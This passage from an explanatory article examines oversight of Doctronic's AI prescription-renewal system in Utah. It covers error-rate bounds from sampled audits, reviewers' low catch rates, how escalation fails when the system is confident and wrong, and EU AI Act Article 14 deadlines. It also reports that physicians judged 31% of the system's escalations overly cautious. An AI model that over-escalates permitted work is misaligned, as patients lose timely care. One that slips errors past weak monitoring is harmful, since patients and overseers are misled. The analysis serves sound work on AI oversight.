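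The calculation assumes that physicians notice every error, but in the patient-message simulation described earlier, they caught only about a third. With that catch rate, the true error rate could be three times as high.

| Cases checked, with no errors found | Highest likely error rate if reviewers catch every error | If they catch a third |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 3.6% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.72% |
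| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.30% |

Doctronic would reach 1,250 cases by the end of the second phase if each patient made one request. Whether 0.24% is low enough depends on the drug, because two unnecessary renewals per 1,000 would hardly matter for an allergy tablet, but two dangerous ones might for an anticoagulant.

The calculation also assumes that later cases resemble the earlier ones. Doctronic's founders hope to add drugs to the list, possibly including diabetes injections, and to adjust the system so that it approves more requests. Either change would make the old results weaker evidence about the new system. Many patients also return to renew a second or third drug. Two renewals for the same person can be wrong for the same reason, such as an unrecorded kidney disease, so they provide less evidence than renewals for two different people.

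### How much a 10% sample misses

Now suppose the system reaches the third phase and makes 50 errors in 10,000 renewals, an error rate of 0.5%. A random 10% sample would contain about five of them. A reviewer who catches 30% of errors would find one or two on average, and none about one time in five. With a 5% sample, the reviewer would find none almost half the time.

Sampling is therefore a very weak way to correct errors. The same reviewer would find about 15 of the 50 errors by checking every renewal. Even the one or two errors found in the sample have already taken effect, and the patient may have been taking the drug for weeks.

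A single sample this small is also an unreliable way to detect a change in the number of errors. If an update to the system doubled the errors from 50 to 100, the reviewer would find three on average, up from one or two. But there would still be about a one in five chance of finding no more than one, in which case officials could easily miss the change. If nothing had changed, there would be nearly a one in five chance of finding three or more, which officials could mistake for an increase.

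A fixed percentage is an odd rule because the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the number of cases checked. If patients made 400 renewals a month, a 10% sample would include 40. Even if physicians found no errors in those 40, the true error rate could still be about 7%. At 40,000 renewals a month, the same rule would require physicians to check 4,000, which might be more than they need. A better approach would be to decide which error rate is unacceptable, calculate how many cases are needed to detect it, and check a larger share of renewals for riskier drugs.

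To interpret the sample, auditors also need to measure their catch rate, the share of errors they find. If an auditor finds three errors in 1,000 cases, the true number in the sample could be three or ten, depending on whether the auditor catches all errors or 30% of them. A hospital could estimate the catch rate by mixing in cases with known errors.

Under the agreement, a language model also checks every case by reviewing the conversation with the patient. This could catch some errors outside the sample, such as the system ignoring a side effect that the patient mentioned. It wouldn't help the metformin patient, though, because nothing in the conversation would reveal the kidney problem.

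### Does the system know when it is unsure?

Once physicians stop checking renewals in advance, patients depend heavily on the system to pass difficult cases to a person. Pharmacists can also refer a renewal to a physician, but they may have no more information about the patient than the system has.

Some escalation triggers are simple rules. For example, a case goes to a physician if the dispensing record shows a newer prescription with a different dose. Such a rule works even when the system is confident, but only if somebody anticipated the problem. Other triggers depend on the system detecting that a case is complex or that the information conflicts. These can catch unexpected problems, but they fail when the system is confident and wrong.

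The share of cases that a system escalates is a poor measure of how well escalation catches its errors. Suppose that patients request 10,000 renewals and the system would wrongly grant 100 of them if it decided every case itself. It sends 28% of the requests to a physician, as Doctronic's system does. If it chose them at random, a physician would see about 28 of the 100 and the other 72 would be renewed without review. If the system were usually uncertain about the cases it would get wrong, and escalated those, a physician would see perhaps 90, leaving only 10.

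In Utah, physicians considered 31% of the escalations, or about 9% of all requests, overly cautious. TechTarget reports that the state's AI office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, said the company could tune the system to approve more requests.

Making the system less cautious could be risky, because physicians identified the unnecessary escalations only after looking at them. If the system could already tell them apart from the necessary ones, it presumably wouldn't have escalated them. A less cautious system will probably approve some cases of both kinds. The state would need to know how many of the new approvals were wrong, and to check a random sample of the system's confident approvals, since the escalation figures don't include errors among those.

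According to the office's published answers, its agreements ensure that a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. That seems unlikely to be entirely true, because Doctronic was charging $4 per renewal in January and a physician's time is expensive.

### What European law will require

The European Union's AI Act leaves room for sampling because it doesn't generally require a person to check every output. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. But when a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone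 acts on it.

The article also says that overseers must be able to remain aware of automation bias. Awareness alone may not help much, since wrong recommendations misled physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training. The requirement that oversight be effective may be more demanding. Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, but a company that had measured its reviewers' catch rate would have much better evidence of effective oversight than one that could show only that someone had clicked "approve".

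These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. A system that renews prescriptions would probably count as a medical device in Europe, so the 2028 date would apply.
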